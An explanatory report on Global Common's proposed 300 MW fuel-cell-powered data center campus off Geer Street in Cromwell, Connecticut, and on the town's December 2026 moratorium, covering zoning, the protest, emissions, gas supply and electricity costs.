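# The Cromwell, Connecticut, data center proposal and the town's six-month moratorium

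## What should a newcomer know about Cromwell and about data centers?

Cromwell is a town of about 14,000 people in central Connecticut, on the west bank of the Connecticut River. In early December 2026 it adopted a six-month moratorium on data centers, during which it will not accept or approve applications to build one. A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. The moratorium came after hundreds of residents protested a plan for what would be the largest data center in the state, as Moritz reported in *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers* (2026).

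### The town and who decides what

Cromwell covers 13.5 square miles and lies 14 miles south of Hartford and 28 miles north of New Haven, according to the town's *About Our Town*. Interstate 91 and Route 9 run through it. National chain stores line Route 372, and smaller independent shops line Route 99 (Main Street). The town also has office complexes, four hotels and the golf course that hosts the PGA Tour's Travelers Championship. Condominiums make up about a fifth of the housing.

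Cromwell has 14,363 people in 5,868 households, according to *Town of Cromwell*, a profile from the Connecticut Conference of Municipalities. That is about 1,060 people per square mile. Owners live in about three quarters of the occupied homes. Homes can be close to industry here. Global Common's *Connecticut Data Center Project* says trucks from a sand-and-gravel operation already use a residential stretch of Geer Street, the road where the developer wants to build.

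Since the November 2013 election, Cromwell has had a council-manager government, in which an elected council sets policy and a professional manager runs the departments from day to day. Mayor James Demetriades and a six-member Town Council hold the legislative power, and Anthony Salvatore is the town manager. A Board of Finance draws up budgets that go to the voters in a referendum. The Town of Cromwell's *Charter* covers ordinances, the town's general local laws, in its article on the council and mayor.

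In Connecticut, a zoning commission normally has the power to "establish, change or repeal" zoning regulations, as UConn's *Roles and Responsibilities of Local Land Use Officials* (2009) explains. Some towns also have a separate planning commission, which may hear certain applications. In Cromwell, the Planning and Zoning Commission does both jobs, writing the zoning regulations and deciding applications under them. Staff in the town's planning office process applications, enforce the rules and help draft revisions, according to the Town of Cromwell's *Planning & Development* page. A resident who wanted the data center stopped therefore had to persuade the commission more than the council. The commission held the public hearing on December 3, which Pennello (2026) covered in *Cromwell passes data center moratorium*.

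### The zoning vocabulary

Zoning regulations divide a town into districts and set what owners may do with land in each, and how closely each use is reviewed. The *Zoning Regulations* (2023) of another Connecticut town describe typical levels of review. Some uses need no zoning approval, while others need a zoning permit, which staff issue. A larger project needs site plan approval from the commission, which checks the applicant's detailed map of buildings, driveways, drainage and other features against the regulations. The highest level is the special permit, for a use that the regulations allow only if it meets stated conditions. The commission decides on a special permit after a public hearing.

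A commission has more room to refuse a special permit than a site plan. A use is allowed "by right" when the regulations already accept it in that district. In western Connecticut, the Town of New Milford's *Chapter 66 Restricted Industrial Zone* lists data processing, along with food processing and research laboratories, among the uses an owner has by right once the commission approves a site plan. The commission there can consider whether the plan follows the rules, but it has already accepted data processing as a use in the zone. With a special permit, whether the use belongs there is still partly open, because the applicant must show that this project, on this site, meets the conditions. Global Common says it has a letter from Cromwell confirming that the zoning of its site allows a data center by right.

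A commission can change what its zoning regulations allow by adopting a text amendment, which is a change to their wording, after a public hearing. An amendment can loosen the rules or tighten them. Wallingford used one to allow data centers after a local developer, Charter Development Group, asked the town to add them to the permitted uses in a district that protects a watershed. The hearing stretched over three months, owners of nearby land objected, and the commission approved a modified version by four votes to one, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Wallingford OKs zoning change to allow data centers*.

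Rewriting the rules takes time, though, and an application that arrives in the meantime may fall under the old wording. Towns use moratoriums to cover that period. The town of Morris's March 2026 draft, *Zoning Moratorium on Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers* (Mullen, 2026), gives the usual reason: the commission needs time to study the effects of a use before it writes permanent rules. A moratorium therefore doesn't decide whether a data center will eventually be built. How far it binds a developer who already has plans is a complicated legal question.

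### What a data center contains

Data centers are large facilities that hold the equipment needed to run computers and networks, chiefly servers and storage systems, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a Rockefeller Institute of Government policy brief (Scott, 2026). A server is a computer that does work for other machines over a network. When someone opens a web page, pays by card or asks a chatbot a question, a server in a data center usually does the computing.

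Much of the building exists to keep those servers running. CyrusOne's data center in Norwalk, in southwestern Connecticut, for example, has 75,000 square feet of computer space on a floor raised three feet, with chillers on the roof to carry off heat. Two utilities supply its electricity, so it can keep running if one fails, and it has more than one telecom provider. Fingerprint-style readers, motion sensors and a perimeter fence help control who gets in. Its cooling system uses no water, though some data centers' systems do.

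Businesses have run data centers since the middle of the twentieth century, but the centers' demand for power has grown. Scott names generative AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage as the sources of rising demand, and of these, AI has the most effect on the size of a single site. AI chips do huge numbers of calculations at once, and one chip can draw several times as much electricity as an ordinary server chip. Training a large model also requires linking thousands of these chips to work as one machine, which is easier when they are close together. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, so a site with more computing also needs more cooling.

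Owners can turn older sites into AI data centers by adding the power and cooling that AI chips need, Pennello (2026) reported in *New England's old buildings and old data centers could be upgraded*. But an old building can hold only so much equipment, and the biggest cloud and AI companies mostly want more. They want what the industry calls hyperscale data centers, which are very large and usually built for one or a few such companies. These typically draw hundreds of megawatts, according to Cleanview's *Data centers in Connecticut*, a tracker based on permits, utility filings and satellite images.

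### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use or supply, equal to one million watts. It is the usual measure of a data center's size because floor area is a poor guide. A data center in Trumbull, not far from Norwalk, has about 228,000 square feet and a capacity of 15 MW, according to Williams in *Aphorio Carter Buys Data Center in Trumbull, Connecticut, for $10M*. The Norwalk data center is smaller, at about 150,000 square feet, but has a capacity of up to 16 MW, so it can power slightly more computing.

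A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of energy a one-megawatt load uses in one hour. At its full 16 MW, the Norwalk data center would use 16 MWh in an hour and 384 MWh in a day. At half power, it would use 8 MWh in an hour, though its capacity would still be 16 MW. Engineers use megawatts to work out how big the wires, generators or gas pipes must be, while the electricity bill depends largely on megawatt-hours.

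Comparisons between data centers can mislead because their power figures may measure different things. Cleanview separates a site's power capacity, which is all the electricity it can draw, from its IT capacity, which is the part that reaches the servers and chips. The rest runs cooling and other equipment. CyrusOne's 16 MW and the "300+ MW" that Global Common gives for Cromwell at full build-out are both IT capacity, so they can be compared directly. Each site's total draw would be higher.

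The two working reactors at the Millstone nuclear power station in Waterford, on the Connecticut coast, produce a combined 2,100 MW, according to CT Mirror. A data center planned in northern Delaware would need 1,200 MW (Spotlight PA, 2025), more than half of Millstone's output.

### Why Connecticut has few data centers, and small ones

There seems to be no agreed count of data centers in Connecticut. Connecticut Public (2025) found published totals ranging from 17 to 59, and the governor's office told reporters that it keeps no tally. In November 2026, Cleanview listed two in operation and none under construction. The totals differ mostly because sources define a data center differently. Some directories count every rented room, while Cleanview counts whole buildings and pays less attention to small sites. Connecticut is a minor location by any of these counts. Cleanview tracks 255 campuses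 in Virginia and five in Connecticut, three of which are only planned.

Connecticut's largest operating data center is the 16 MW site in Norwalk. CyrusOne calls it the state's largest, and Cleanview ranks it first by power. A widely seen comparison, from Pennello's report on the Cromwell vote, put the proposal at at least 60 times the size of the state's largest operating data center. By IT capacity, the ratio is about 19, which is a safer figure and still a very large increase. A ratio of 60 would mean that the largest site had only about 5 MW, but Norwalk and Trumbull each have around three times that.

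The Hartford Business Journal (2026) reported that experts attribute the shortage mainly to dense population and high energy costs. Density matters because the biggest campuses take a lot of land. Spotlight PA reported that one planned for Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, would put 15 buildings on about 1,280 acres, or two square miles, which is about 15 percent of Cromwell's area. Sites that large are scarce in a state of small, settled towns, and almost any large parcel has neighbors.

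Commercial customers in Connecticut pay about 21 to 23 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, compared with 13.19 cents nationally, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Grid Pressure* (2026). At those rates, a 16 MW load running at full power all year would cost $29 million to $32 million in Connecticut and about $18.5 million at the national average. For a 300 MW load, the difference would be more than $200 million a year. The actual difference would be smaller, because no data center runs at full power all year and very large customers often pay less than the average commercial rate. But electricity is a data center's largest running cost, so a company that can build anywhere has a strong reason to build outside Connecticut.

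Tax breaks have not made up the difference. In 2021 the legislature offered exemptions from sales, use and property taxes for up to 20 years to data center projects investing at least $200 million, with a lower threshold in designated enterprise zones and a longer term for the largest projects. By February 2026 only the insurer Cigna had applied, to upgrade its existing data center in Windsor.

Connecticut does offer closeness to customers. DeSantis, of the operator 365 Data Centers, told the Hartford Business Journal that the state was not "a deeply logical place" for a great many data centers, and that if he ran one there it would probably be in Fairfield County, near New York City. Companies that rent space for their own machines like to be able to reach them by train or a short drive. That helps explain why Norwalk and Trumbull, both in Fairfield County, have modest data centers, but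 it does much less to explain why a company would build a hyperscale campus in the state.

Developers have proposed large data centers in Connecticut before. The proposal most like Cromwell's was NE Edge's plan for 1.5 million square feet of data center space beside the Millstone nuclear plant, which would have drawn 300 MW directly from the plant's reactors. It stalled in January 2024, when the Connecticut Siting Council, which decides where power plants and other energy facilities may be built, refused a boundary change that the plan needed. In Bloomfield, Atlas Capital Group outlined a data center of about a million square feet in 2025 but had not filed a formal application by February 2026.

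Some developers now propose to generate electricity at the data center instead of drawing it from the grid. ReNew Developers plans a 4 MW data center in Bristol that would run on fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas or hydrogen through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Its chief executive, John Matheson, argues that this avoids the grid's high rates and the years-long wait for a new connection, though the equipment costs a lot up front. He also thinks small data centers suit Connecticut best. Global Common wants to use fuel cells in Cromwell at about 75 times the capacity of the Bristol project.

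Governor Ned Lamont turned against large data centers while these plans were forming. In February 2025 he was encouraging data centers across Connecticut and dismissed the idea of local resistance, saying "there's no NIMBY [not in my back yard] when it comes to data centers." A year later he told the legislature that Connecticut would hold back new data centers that did not bring extra generating capacity, but his office had not drafted a bill, according to the Hartford Business Journal. By September 2026 he saw no place in the state for massive data centers, as Roman reported in *Lamont says no to big data centers in CT* (2026).

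## What was proposed for Cromwell?

Global Common LLC, an energy developer based in Garden City, New York, wants to build a data center campus off Geer Street. At full size, the campus would have at least 300 MW of IT capacity, and on-site fuel cells would make most of its electricity from natural gas. When the town voted for its moratorium, Global Common did not own the land, was looking for partners, and did not expect to apply to the town until early 2027.

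Even so, Cromwell had a named developer with a particular piece of land, which is more than most towns that have acted against data centers had. Moritz and Lockhart (2026), in *Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash*, reported that efforts to pause or ban data centers in the state had outpaced proposals to build them.

### The land

The site is 159 acres, just under 2 percent of the town. LoopNet's commercial property listing, *Geer St Cromwell 130 Acres*, lists the address as 76 Geer Street and the zoning as BP (probably short for business park).

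Global Common says it has an exclusive option to buy two parcels. An option gives a developer the right, but not the obligation, to buy on agreed terms within a set time, so someone else still owns the land. The owner's name, the price and the option's expiration date are unconfirmed. The expiration date could matter a good deal, because a six-month delay could end the project if the option expires in 2027 but would have little effect if it has years to run.

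The completed campus would occupy some 53 acres, about a third of the site. Global Common says it would preserve open space along Geer Street and close the sand-and-gravel trucking operation that now uses the road. It has drawn a preliminary layout, and an image on its project page shows the fuel cells in the northeastern corner. The number of buildings, their height and their floor area are unconfirmed.

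### The pipelines and the price of power

Three interstate gas pipelines owned by the Canadian company Enbridge cross the property in a single strip. They largely explain why anyone would plan a hyperscale campus in a state with such expensive electricity. Global Common puts the net cost of energy from its own fuel cells at under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than half what Connecticut's commercial customers pay on average and below the national average of about 13 cents.

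That estimate depends on renewable energy credits, which qualifying generators earn for each megawatt-hour they produce and can sell. Connecticut puts fuel cells in its top class of renewable sources, even when they run on natural gas. Global Common cites recent prices of about $34 per credit for 2028, or 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Without the credits, a cost of 10 cents would be 13.4 cents, roughly the national average. So most of the price advantage that Global Common claims over the rest of the country comes from a state policy, and the pipelines alone would only bring Connecticut's cost to about that average.

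By late September 2026 the company had signed a gas supply agreement with Emera Energy, an energy trading firm. It had also asked Enbridge for 20 years of "firm" transportation (reserved pipeline space) at a fixed price from a hub at Ramapo to the site. It was still arranging transport further upstream and supply from producers in the Marcellus shale, the gas-bearing rock under Pennsylvania and neighboring states. The company expected to sign the final Enbridge contract in October, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

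The fuel cells are a bigger uncertainty than the gas. Global Common does not name a manufacturer. One nearby candidate would be FuelCell Energy of Danbury, which was making about 41 MW of fuel cells a year at its Torrington factory in early 2026, according to the Hartford Business Journal. The factory could make 100 MW a year. Even at that rate, 300 MW would take three years, longer than the 26 to 32 months Global Common has scheduled for the whole campus. *Long-awaited fuel cell park at sub base becomes commercially operational for CMEEC* reports that in 2023 FuelCell Energy's chief executive put its projects worldwide at more than 220 MW across more than 50 sites, with 15 MW at its Bridgeport site. Cromwell alone would need more than that total. Larger manufacturers, such as Bloom Energy in California, might be able to fill such a big order.

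### The April listing and the September plan

The property listing almost certainly describes the plan that residents protested, though several details had changed by the end of September. It was online by April 2026, months before the protest, and gives the same developer, street, 300 MW figure, fuel cells and three Enbridge pipelines as Global Common's later description. No second data center proposal for Cromwell has come to light, and *Cromwell to vote on moratorium to block data center developer* (Moritz and Lockhart, 2026) described a vote meant to stall one proposed project.

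| | LoopNet listing, April 2026 | Global Common, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 130 acres, one lot | 159 acres, with an option on two parcels |
| Full size | 300 MW, with room for more than 500 MW | "300+ MW" of IT capacity |
| First phase | None given | About 40 MW of IT capacity |
| Timetable | Operating in the second quarter of 2028 | First phase 18–21 months after a deposit on equipment, full size 26–32 months after |
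| Town's position | "Strong municipal support already secured" | A letter confirming that the zoning allows a data center by right |
| Partners sought | Tenants and equity partners | Land buyers, joint ventures or other partners |

The changes in size and timing probably matter more than the added land. The figure of more than 500 MW had disappeared by September. Global Common may have given up on it or only stopped advertising it, since "300+" sets no upper limit. The 40 MW first phase would be large for Connecticut, at two and a half times the size of CyrusOne's Norwalk data center, but small for the companies that build hyperscale campuses. Global Common says it could build the rest soon afterward or over several years, so the first application might show only a fraction of the eventual campus.

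The 2028 opening date no longer fits the company's own schedule. Even on the faster of its two estimates, Global Common would have had to put down a deposit on the fuel cells by the end of December 2026, before applying for permission to install them, to have the first phase running by the end of June 2028. If it waited to pay the deposit until the moratorium ended, around June 2027, the first phase would open between about December 2028 and March 2029, and the full campus between about August 2029 and February 2030. Those dates assume that the town approves the plan immediately and that someone is ready to pay.

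### Who would build it, and for whom

Global Common calls itself a leading developer of renewable and fossil fuel energy projects. Its website has separate sections for power projects, data centers, and biofuels and renewable natural gas (methane captured from waste). That background suits the energy half of the Cromwell plan, but it is unconfirmed whether the company has ever finished a data center. Its account of the Cromwell project mentions no completed data centers and no fuel cell installation close to this scale.

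An inexperienced data center developer can bring in an experienced one, and Global Common seems to intend something similar. In April it was looking for "qualified tenants and equity partners," meaning companies to use the computing space and investors to share ownership. By September it was open to joint ventures and "powered land sales." In a powered land sale, a developer gets control of a site, arranges the energy supply and perhaps the permits, and sells the package to a company that will build the data center.

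Global Common might therefore never build or run the data center it has proposed. Its promises to leave two thirds of the site empty and to end the gravel truck traffic would reliably bind a later owner only if they became part of an approved plan or another enforceable agreement.

No tenant has been confirmed, and nobody has publicly committed to running AI at the site. The listing was aimed at "hyperscale and enterprise tenants," and the September description offers quick connections for finance, biotech, AI and general business customers. People in Cromwell have reasonably discussed the project as an AI data center, because few other users need 300 MW in one place. A finance or biotech customer would more likely take a share of the first phase than the whole campus.

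Global Common also gives no total cost for the buildings, the fuel cells or the computers, and no financing has been announced. It offers more information in a private data room to those who sign a nondisclosure agreement. That is normal when a company is seeking investors, but it leaves residents and the town without figures to check. It also makes any forecast of tax revenue uncertain, because taxes depend on the value of the buildings and equipment.

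### The claim of "strong municipal support"

No public statement has come to light in which the mayor, the town manager or the Planning and Zoning Commission confirms or denies this phrase in the listing.

Global Common's later wording suggests where the claim of municipal support may have come from. By September the company had stopped advertising that support and cited the zoning letter instead. Such a letter states only whether the regulations already list a use as allowed on a piece of land, and the answer doesn't depend on the town employee's opinion of the project. A developer's broker could easily describe that letter as support. Someone at town hall may also have encouraged the company in conversation, as officials often do when a business proposes a large investment. The letter's author and date would help to settle this, but both are unconfirmed.

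Any support in April was not a commitment to approve a project, because the commission had no application before it at the time. Eight months later, it voted for the moratorium.

### Would it be 60 times the size of the state's largest?

Pennello reported that the Cromwell data center would be 60 times the size of the one in Norwalk, but the measure behind that figure is unconfirmed. It isn't IT capacity, because by that measure Cromwell would be about 19 times the size of Norwalk, or 31 times using the abandoned figure of 500 MW. Sixty times Norwalk's capacity would be 960 MW.

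The sixtyfold comparison is no more plausible for floor area. Sixty times Norwalk's 150,000 square feet would be 9 million square feet, or about 207 acres. Fitting that on the 53 acres Global Common expects to occupy would require four stories of data center covering every acre, with no room for fuel cells, roads or parking.

The factor of 60 could also come from comparing land areas. Dividing Cromwell's 159 acres by 60 gives about 2.7 acres, a believable plot for an older data center in a built-up area. That comparison would be accurate but not very informative, since most of the Cromwell site would stay empty. Or someone may have divided Cromwell's full 300 MW by the 5 MW that a data center with a capacity of 16 MW might draw on an ordinary day. That would overstate the difference, because it compares one data center's maximum load with the other's typical load.

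The campus would be the largest data center in Connecticut, as claimed, if Global Common builds most of it. But it would not be clearly larger than every other data center proposed in the state. Cleanview still lists NE Edge's project beside the Millstone nuclear plant as planned, also at 300 MW. According to CT Examiner's *Plans for Massive Data Center Linked to Nuclear Power Spark Debate* (2024), that project would be the largest single user of electricity in the state. The Cromwell campus would use about as much electricity, though most of it would not pass through the public grid.

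### What the town had received

As of September 29, 2026, Global Common had finished a preliminary site plan but had not applied for site plan approval. It expected to apply in early 2027. In the main text of its project page, the company states that it had not yet filed an application, although a caption there describes the layout as "currently under review." The caption may refer to the company's own review or to an informal look by town staff, who often comment on a plan before a developer submits it.

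No filing between then and the December 3 hearing has been confirmed. The planning office's records are worth checking for one, because a developer who expects a moratorium has a reason to apply early, and the date of an application can determine which rules govern it.

The project may need approval from the Connecticut Siting Council as well as the town, because 300 MW of fuel cells would amount to a sizable power plant. The company's published permitting plans cover the site plan and air permits but do not mention the council, and no application to it has been confirmed.

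The people who argued over the project that autumn had no formal application to read. Cromwell's Board of Education discussed the data center's possible effects and parents' concerns in November, according to NBC Connecticut. Parents would most want answers to questions such as how close the buildings would stand to homes and how loud the equipment would be, which a developer normally has to address in a site plan application and the studies that go with it.

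## How did the protest grow, and how did the town come to vote?

Opposition to the data center was public by November 2026. The Planning and Zoning Commission held its hearing on December 3 and adopted the moratorium. The vote count and the number of speakers are unconfirmed.

### From the listing to the school board

It is unclear when most residents first learned of the plan. Global Common had been advertising it to tenants and investors on LoopNet since at least April, but few neighbors would have had a reason to look there. Without an application, the town had nothing to announce or hold a hearing on.

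By November, parents' concerns had reached the Board of Education, according to NBC Connecticut. A school board has no say in zoning, and it is unconfirmed whether this one took a position on the data center.

Residents who wanted the town to act before an application arrived had a recent example in East Lyme, on the Connecticut coast. Moritz and Lockhart reported that the zoning commission there voted unanimously in October to ban data centers indefinitely, although nobody had announced a plan to build one.

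### An earlier fight on Geer Street

No organizer, petition or social media group has been confirmed for the campaign against the data center. But people in Cromwell had successfully organized against a huge project on Geer Street before.

Scannell Properties had proposed a million-square-foot distribution center on nursery land at Geer Street and Shunpike Road, under the name "Project Donkey Kong." Opponents objected to the noise, pollution, traffic and a scale that didn't suit the town, many of the same concerns that residents of Willington, another Connecticut town, had raised about a similar plan. About 150 people joined a private Facebook group called "Defeating Donkey Kong," and a fundraising campaign raised just over $17,000 for legal fees and technical help, according to The Day's *Cromwell says ‘no’ to a mega-warehouse*. The group told its members to study the town's zoning and wetlands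 regulations, warning that "an emotional crusade" would not win. An online petition, *Citizens against Project Donkey Kong*, drew 925 supporters.

It is unconfirmed whether the same people organized against the data center, or whether the nursery land is part of Global Common's site. Still, some residents probably learned from the warehouse fight how the commission works and which rules to read.

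The warehouse petition asked the town to refuse any special permit. Global Common says the regulations allow a data center on the new site by right. If so, opponents of the data center had no special permit to fight and good reason to seek a change in the rules instead, before an application arrived.

### The moratorium proposal

It is not confirmed who proposed the moratorium. The commission, town staff or residents could have done so, since anyone can petition a zoning commission to change its regulations.

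The moratorium proposal was probably in writing by November 23. A Connecticut commission normally adopts a moratorium as a change to its zoning regulations, and state law requires it to file the proposed wording with the town clerk at least ten days before the hearing. The school board's discussion was also in November, so the drafting may have started before parents raised their concerns there. On December 2, Moritz and Lockhart reported that a vote could come that week.

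### The hearing and the vote

Hundreds of residents protested, according to Moritz. Most were probably at the December 3 hearing, but there may have been an earlier gathering too. The photographs with both of CT Mirror's December stories have "1201" in their file names, which suggests that a photographer was in Cromwell on December 1, perhaps at a protest or only to photograph the site.

Even 200 people would be more than 1 percent of the town's population, a large crowd for a zoning matter. But turnout is a poor measure of opinion in the whole town, because people who expect a project to harm them are much more likely to show up than people who mildly favor it.

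One resident told Pennello that everything about the project was a concern, including noise, air, water and electricity. At least one person at the hearing spoke in favor of the data center. It is unconfirmed whether that speaker had any connection to Global Common or whether the company sent anyone to make its case.

The commission probably voted the same night, since Moritz reported the result early the next afternoon. State law requires a majority of all members, not just those present, to change zoning regulations. If the commission adopted the moratorium in the usual way, at least that many members must have voted for it.

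Each member's vote should be public by about December 7, because Connecticut's freedom of information law requires town bodies to make a record of votes available within 48 hours, not counting weekends. The minutes should follow about a week later. They should also include the commission's reasons, because state law requires a commission to record why it changed a regulation.

Commissioners also had a political reason to listen to the crowd, because Cromwell's voters elect members of the commission. The most recent election was on November 4, 2025, according to the Connecticut Secretary of the State. Richard Nordmann, a Democrat, and three Republicans ran, and the state's record lists Nordmann as a winner. How he voted on the moratorium is unconfirmed.

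### Other officials

Mayor James Demetriades, town manager Anthony Salvatore and the state legislators who represent Cromwell have no confirmed public position on the data center or the moratorium. None of them had a vote on the moratorium. Governor Lamont had already opposed massive data centers in September, so the commission did not go against him when it stopped this one for six months.

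## Are the worries about gas, air quality and electricity bills sound?

If fuel cells supplied all its electricity, the campus would add very little smog-forming pollution or soot to Cromwell's air, but at full size it would emit roughly 0.8 to 1 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Its effect on other people's electricity bills would probably be small for most of the year, but this is harder to judge because much depends on how heavily the campus would use the public grid, and Global Common has not published a figure for that.

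### What residents and the developer have said

One resident told Pennello that their worries included air and electricity. It is unconfirmed whether anyone testified about these subjects in more detail at the December 3 hearing, or whether the developer replied.

Global Common had already answered in general terms in September, saying that fuel cells have "negligible emissions of criteria pollutants," the common pollutants, such as soot and nitrogen dioxide, that federal air quality standards cover. The company gives no figure for carbon dioxide. The campus would generate its own electricity and use the grid only for offices and, if necessary, "auxiliary loads."

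### How a fuel cell makes electricity from gas

Connecticut has already reviewed a smaller project of this kind. ReNew Developers, the company behind the Bristol project, proposed 18 MW of solid oxide fuel cells from Bloom Energy for a data center in Colchester, as state staff described in the Connecticut Siting Council's *Petition No. 1533A* (2023). Global Common may choose another type of fuel cell, but the chemistry would be similar.

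Natural gas is mostly methane, a compound of carbon and hydrogen. A filter removes the sulfur that gas companies add for smell, because sulfur damages the fuel cell. Heat and steam then break the methane down into hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which flow along one side of a thin ceramic plate while hot air flows along the other. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons, and the electric charge lets it move through the ceramic to the fuel side. There it combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to form water and carbon dioxide, and gives up the extra electrons. The electrons can't go back through the ceramic, so they flow through a wire as an electric current.

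A gas turbine burns natural gas, and the hot exhaust spins blades that turn a generator. A diesel engine burns oil inside cylinders to push pistons. In both, the flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Diesel engines also produce soot. A fuel cell has no flame and runs at a lower temperature, so it makes almost no nitrogen oxides. It still produces carbon dioxide, because its methane fuel contains carbon.

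The technology works, but nobody has run it at this scale on one site. Bloom's largest installation is an 80 MW plant in South Korea, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. The closest match to Cromwell's project is a 300 MW data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where the developer DataOne wants to use Bloom's fuel cells. The Colchester design put 60 units on about an acre. At that density, 300 MW would take about 1,000 units on 17 acres.

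### The numbers for 300 MW

These estimates assume that the fuel cells produce a constant 300 MW all year and perform like the ones in the Colchester filing, which lists emissions of 679 to 833 pounds of carbon dioxide and 0.01 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 300 MW × 8,760 hours | 2.63 million MWh |
| Carbon dioxide per year | 2.63 million MWh × 679 to 833 lb | 1.78 to 2.19 billion lb, or 0.81 to 0.99 million metric tons |
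| Nitrogen oxides per year | 2.63 million MWh × 0.01 lb | 26,000 lb, or 13 US tons |
| Gas per day | 300,000 kW × 5,800 to 7,120 Btu per kWh × 24 hours | 42 to 51 billion Btu, or about 40 to 49 million cubic feet |

The gas estimate depends on the heat rate, the amount of fuel energy a generator uses to make one kilowatt-hour. The Colchester report doesn't include one, but the carbon figures imply it. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so a fuel cell that emits 679 pounds per MWh must use about 5,800 Btu per kWh, and one that emits 833 pounds must use about 7,120. At those rates, the cells turn between 48 and 59 percent of the gas's energy into electricity. The range probably reflects the efficiency that fuel cells lose as they age. In Colchester, Bloom would replace the working parts every five years.

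A constant 300 MW is a simplification. Data centers rarely run at full load all year, which would lower the totals, but 300 MW covers only the computing equipment, so cooling would raise them. These effects could cancel out. If the computers averaged 80 percent of their maximum and cooling and other equipment added a quarter to their use, the campus would need the same 2.63 million MWh.

Connecticut's homes and businesses buy roughly 27 million MWh of electricity a year, so the campus would use about a tenth as much as the whole state does now.

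### Carbon dioxide

A fuel cell's low emissions of other pollutants can mislead people about its effect on the climate. At the Vineland hearing, Bloom vice president Marisa Blackshire testified that the fuel cells would produce very little ordinary air pollution. Under cross-examination, she confirmed that they would emit about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year, WHYY reported. That figure matches the top of the range for Cromwell, which suggests the Colchester rates still hold for a much larger and newer project.

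A million metric tons of carbon dioxide is about what 215,000 typical American cars emit in a year. That figure leaves out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches the site. Over a century, a ton of methane traps about 30 times as much heat as a ton of carbon dioxide. If 1 percent of the gas leaked, the campus's effect on the climate would be about a tenth larger.

Connecticut still treats this power as renewable. The Connecticut Siting Council's staff concluded that the Colchester plant would reduce smog and acid rain and, to a lesser extent, climate change. That makes sense if the fuel cells replace dirtier power plants, but a new data center adds demand, so its fuel cells would add emissions instead of replacing any. The state is trying to reach a carbon-free electricity supply by 2040, and a plant with a 25-year life that opened in 2029 would run until 2054.

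The Colchester units would come with equipment that can capture 95 percent of their carbon dioxide. Capturing it helps only if someone then stores it permanently or uses it in a way that keeps it out of the air. Global Common has announced no plan to do either in Cromwell.

Fuel cells still have some advantage over the likely alternatives. A modern gas power plant that also uses its exhaust heat emits roughly 750 to 900 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh, slightly more than the fuel cells would. If the campus bought its electricity from New England's grid instead, gas plants would probably produce most of the extra supply. A company that could not build in Cromwell might also build in another state and use gas there. Stopping the campus would keep its emissions out of Connecticut's total but might cut global emissions by much less.

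### Local air and backup generators

Thirteen tons of nitrogen oxides a year is very little for a plant of this size. Global Common says its fuel cells would avoid the delays of Title V, the federal permit program for large sources of air pollution. That is plausible for the fuel cells alone, because 13 tons is below the nitrogen oxide threshold both in much of the country (100 tons a year) and in areas with severe smog (25 tons). The project would also take the gravel trucks off Geer Street, removing some diesel exhaust near the homes.

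Backup generators could change that, but Global Common mentions none, and whether the plan includes any is unconfirmed. Most large data centers have diesel generators for emergencies, and federal rules allow a big emergency generator to emit about 14 pounds of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per MWh. At that rate, generators supplying the full 300 MW could emit as much of this pollution in just over six hours as the fuel cells would emit in nitrogen oxides all year. Owners also test their generators regularly, so any generators would produce some diesel exhaust even in a year without a power failure.

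A campus that relies on gas needs a plan for losing its supply. The LoopNet listing promised a "redundant" supply from the three pipelines, but they share one strip of land and one owner, so a single accident could shut down all three. In Vineland, DataOne first proposed 32 gas engines, five of them for backup, and six diesel generators. After a public outcry over air pollution, it replaced the engines with fuel cells and added a 1.5-million-gallon tank of liquefied natural gas in case the pipeline failed. The Colchester data center would instead stay connected to the grid, with a breaker to disconnect it during an outage so that the fuel cells could keep it running.

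Each backup option would create a different problem. Diesel generators would pollute the local air, a gas tank would raise safety questions, and a full-size grid connection would weaken the claim that the campus supplies itself. Residents can't tell which of these they would get until Global Common says what would happen if the gas supply stopped. The concern about air quality is therefore a weak objection to fuel cells, but a good reason to ask for a complete list of equipment.

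### Gas in winter

The campus would need 40 to 49 million cubic feet of gas a day. Enbridge's Algonquin system, the main gas route across Connecticut from New York, can carry about 3 billion cubic feet a day, so the campus would use around 1.5 percent of its capacity. In spring or fall, the system could probably supply that much without much trouble.

On the coldest winter days, homes and businesses that heat with gas use most of the pipeline space into New England. Local gas companies reserve space for those customers in advance. Many power plants don't reserve space and buy whatever is left. When little is left, gas prices jump, and these plants either pay more or switch to oil or liquefied natural gas.

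Global Common wants firm transportation, meaning reserved pipeline capacity, for the campus. Heating customers would keep their own reservations. If the campus's share came out of existing capacity, power plants without reservations would probably get less gas. Efficient gas plants could otherwise generate about 250 to 300 MW with the gas the campus used each day, and the region would have to replace that electricity from more expensive sources.

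Other gas users would lose little or nothing if Enbridge enlarged the system to match the campus's needs and the campus helped pay for it. Global Common made its request in an open season, in which a pipeline company invites customers to bid for space, often to find out whether an expansion would pay. The listing described the project as an "Anchor Shipper," meaning a large customer whose long-term commitment helps justify an expansion. But whether Enbridge plans to expand for Cromwell is unconfirmed, and building the expansion could take longer than installing the fuel cells.

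### Can a data center that makes its own power raise other people's bills?

Developers and the governor's office have argued that private generation protects other customers. DataOne's attorney, Michael Fralinger, told the Vineland planning board that the project would bear all of its own financial risk and that its energy needs "are not subsidized by existing electric or natural gas customers." Rob Blanchard, a spokesman for Governor Lamont, said large new users should bring new generation so the economy can grow without raising electricity costs for residents and small businesses, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Legislation would codify ‘bring your own power’ mandate for data centers*.

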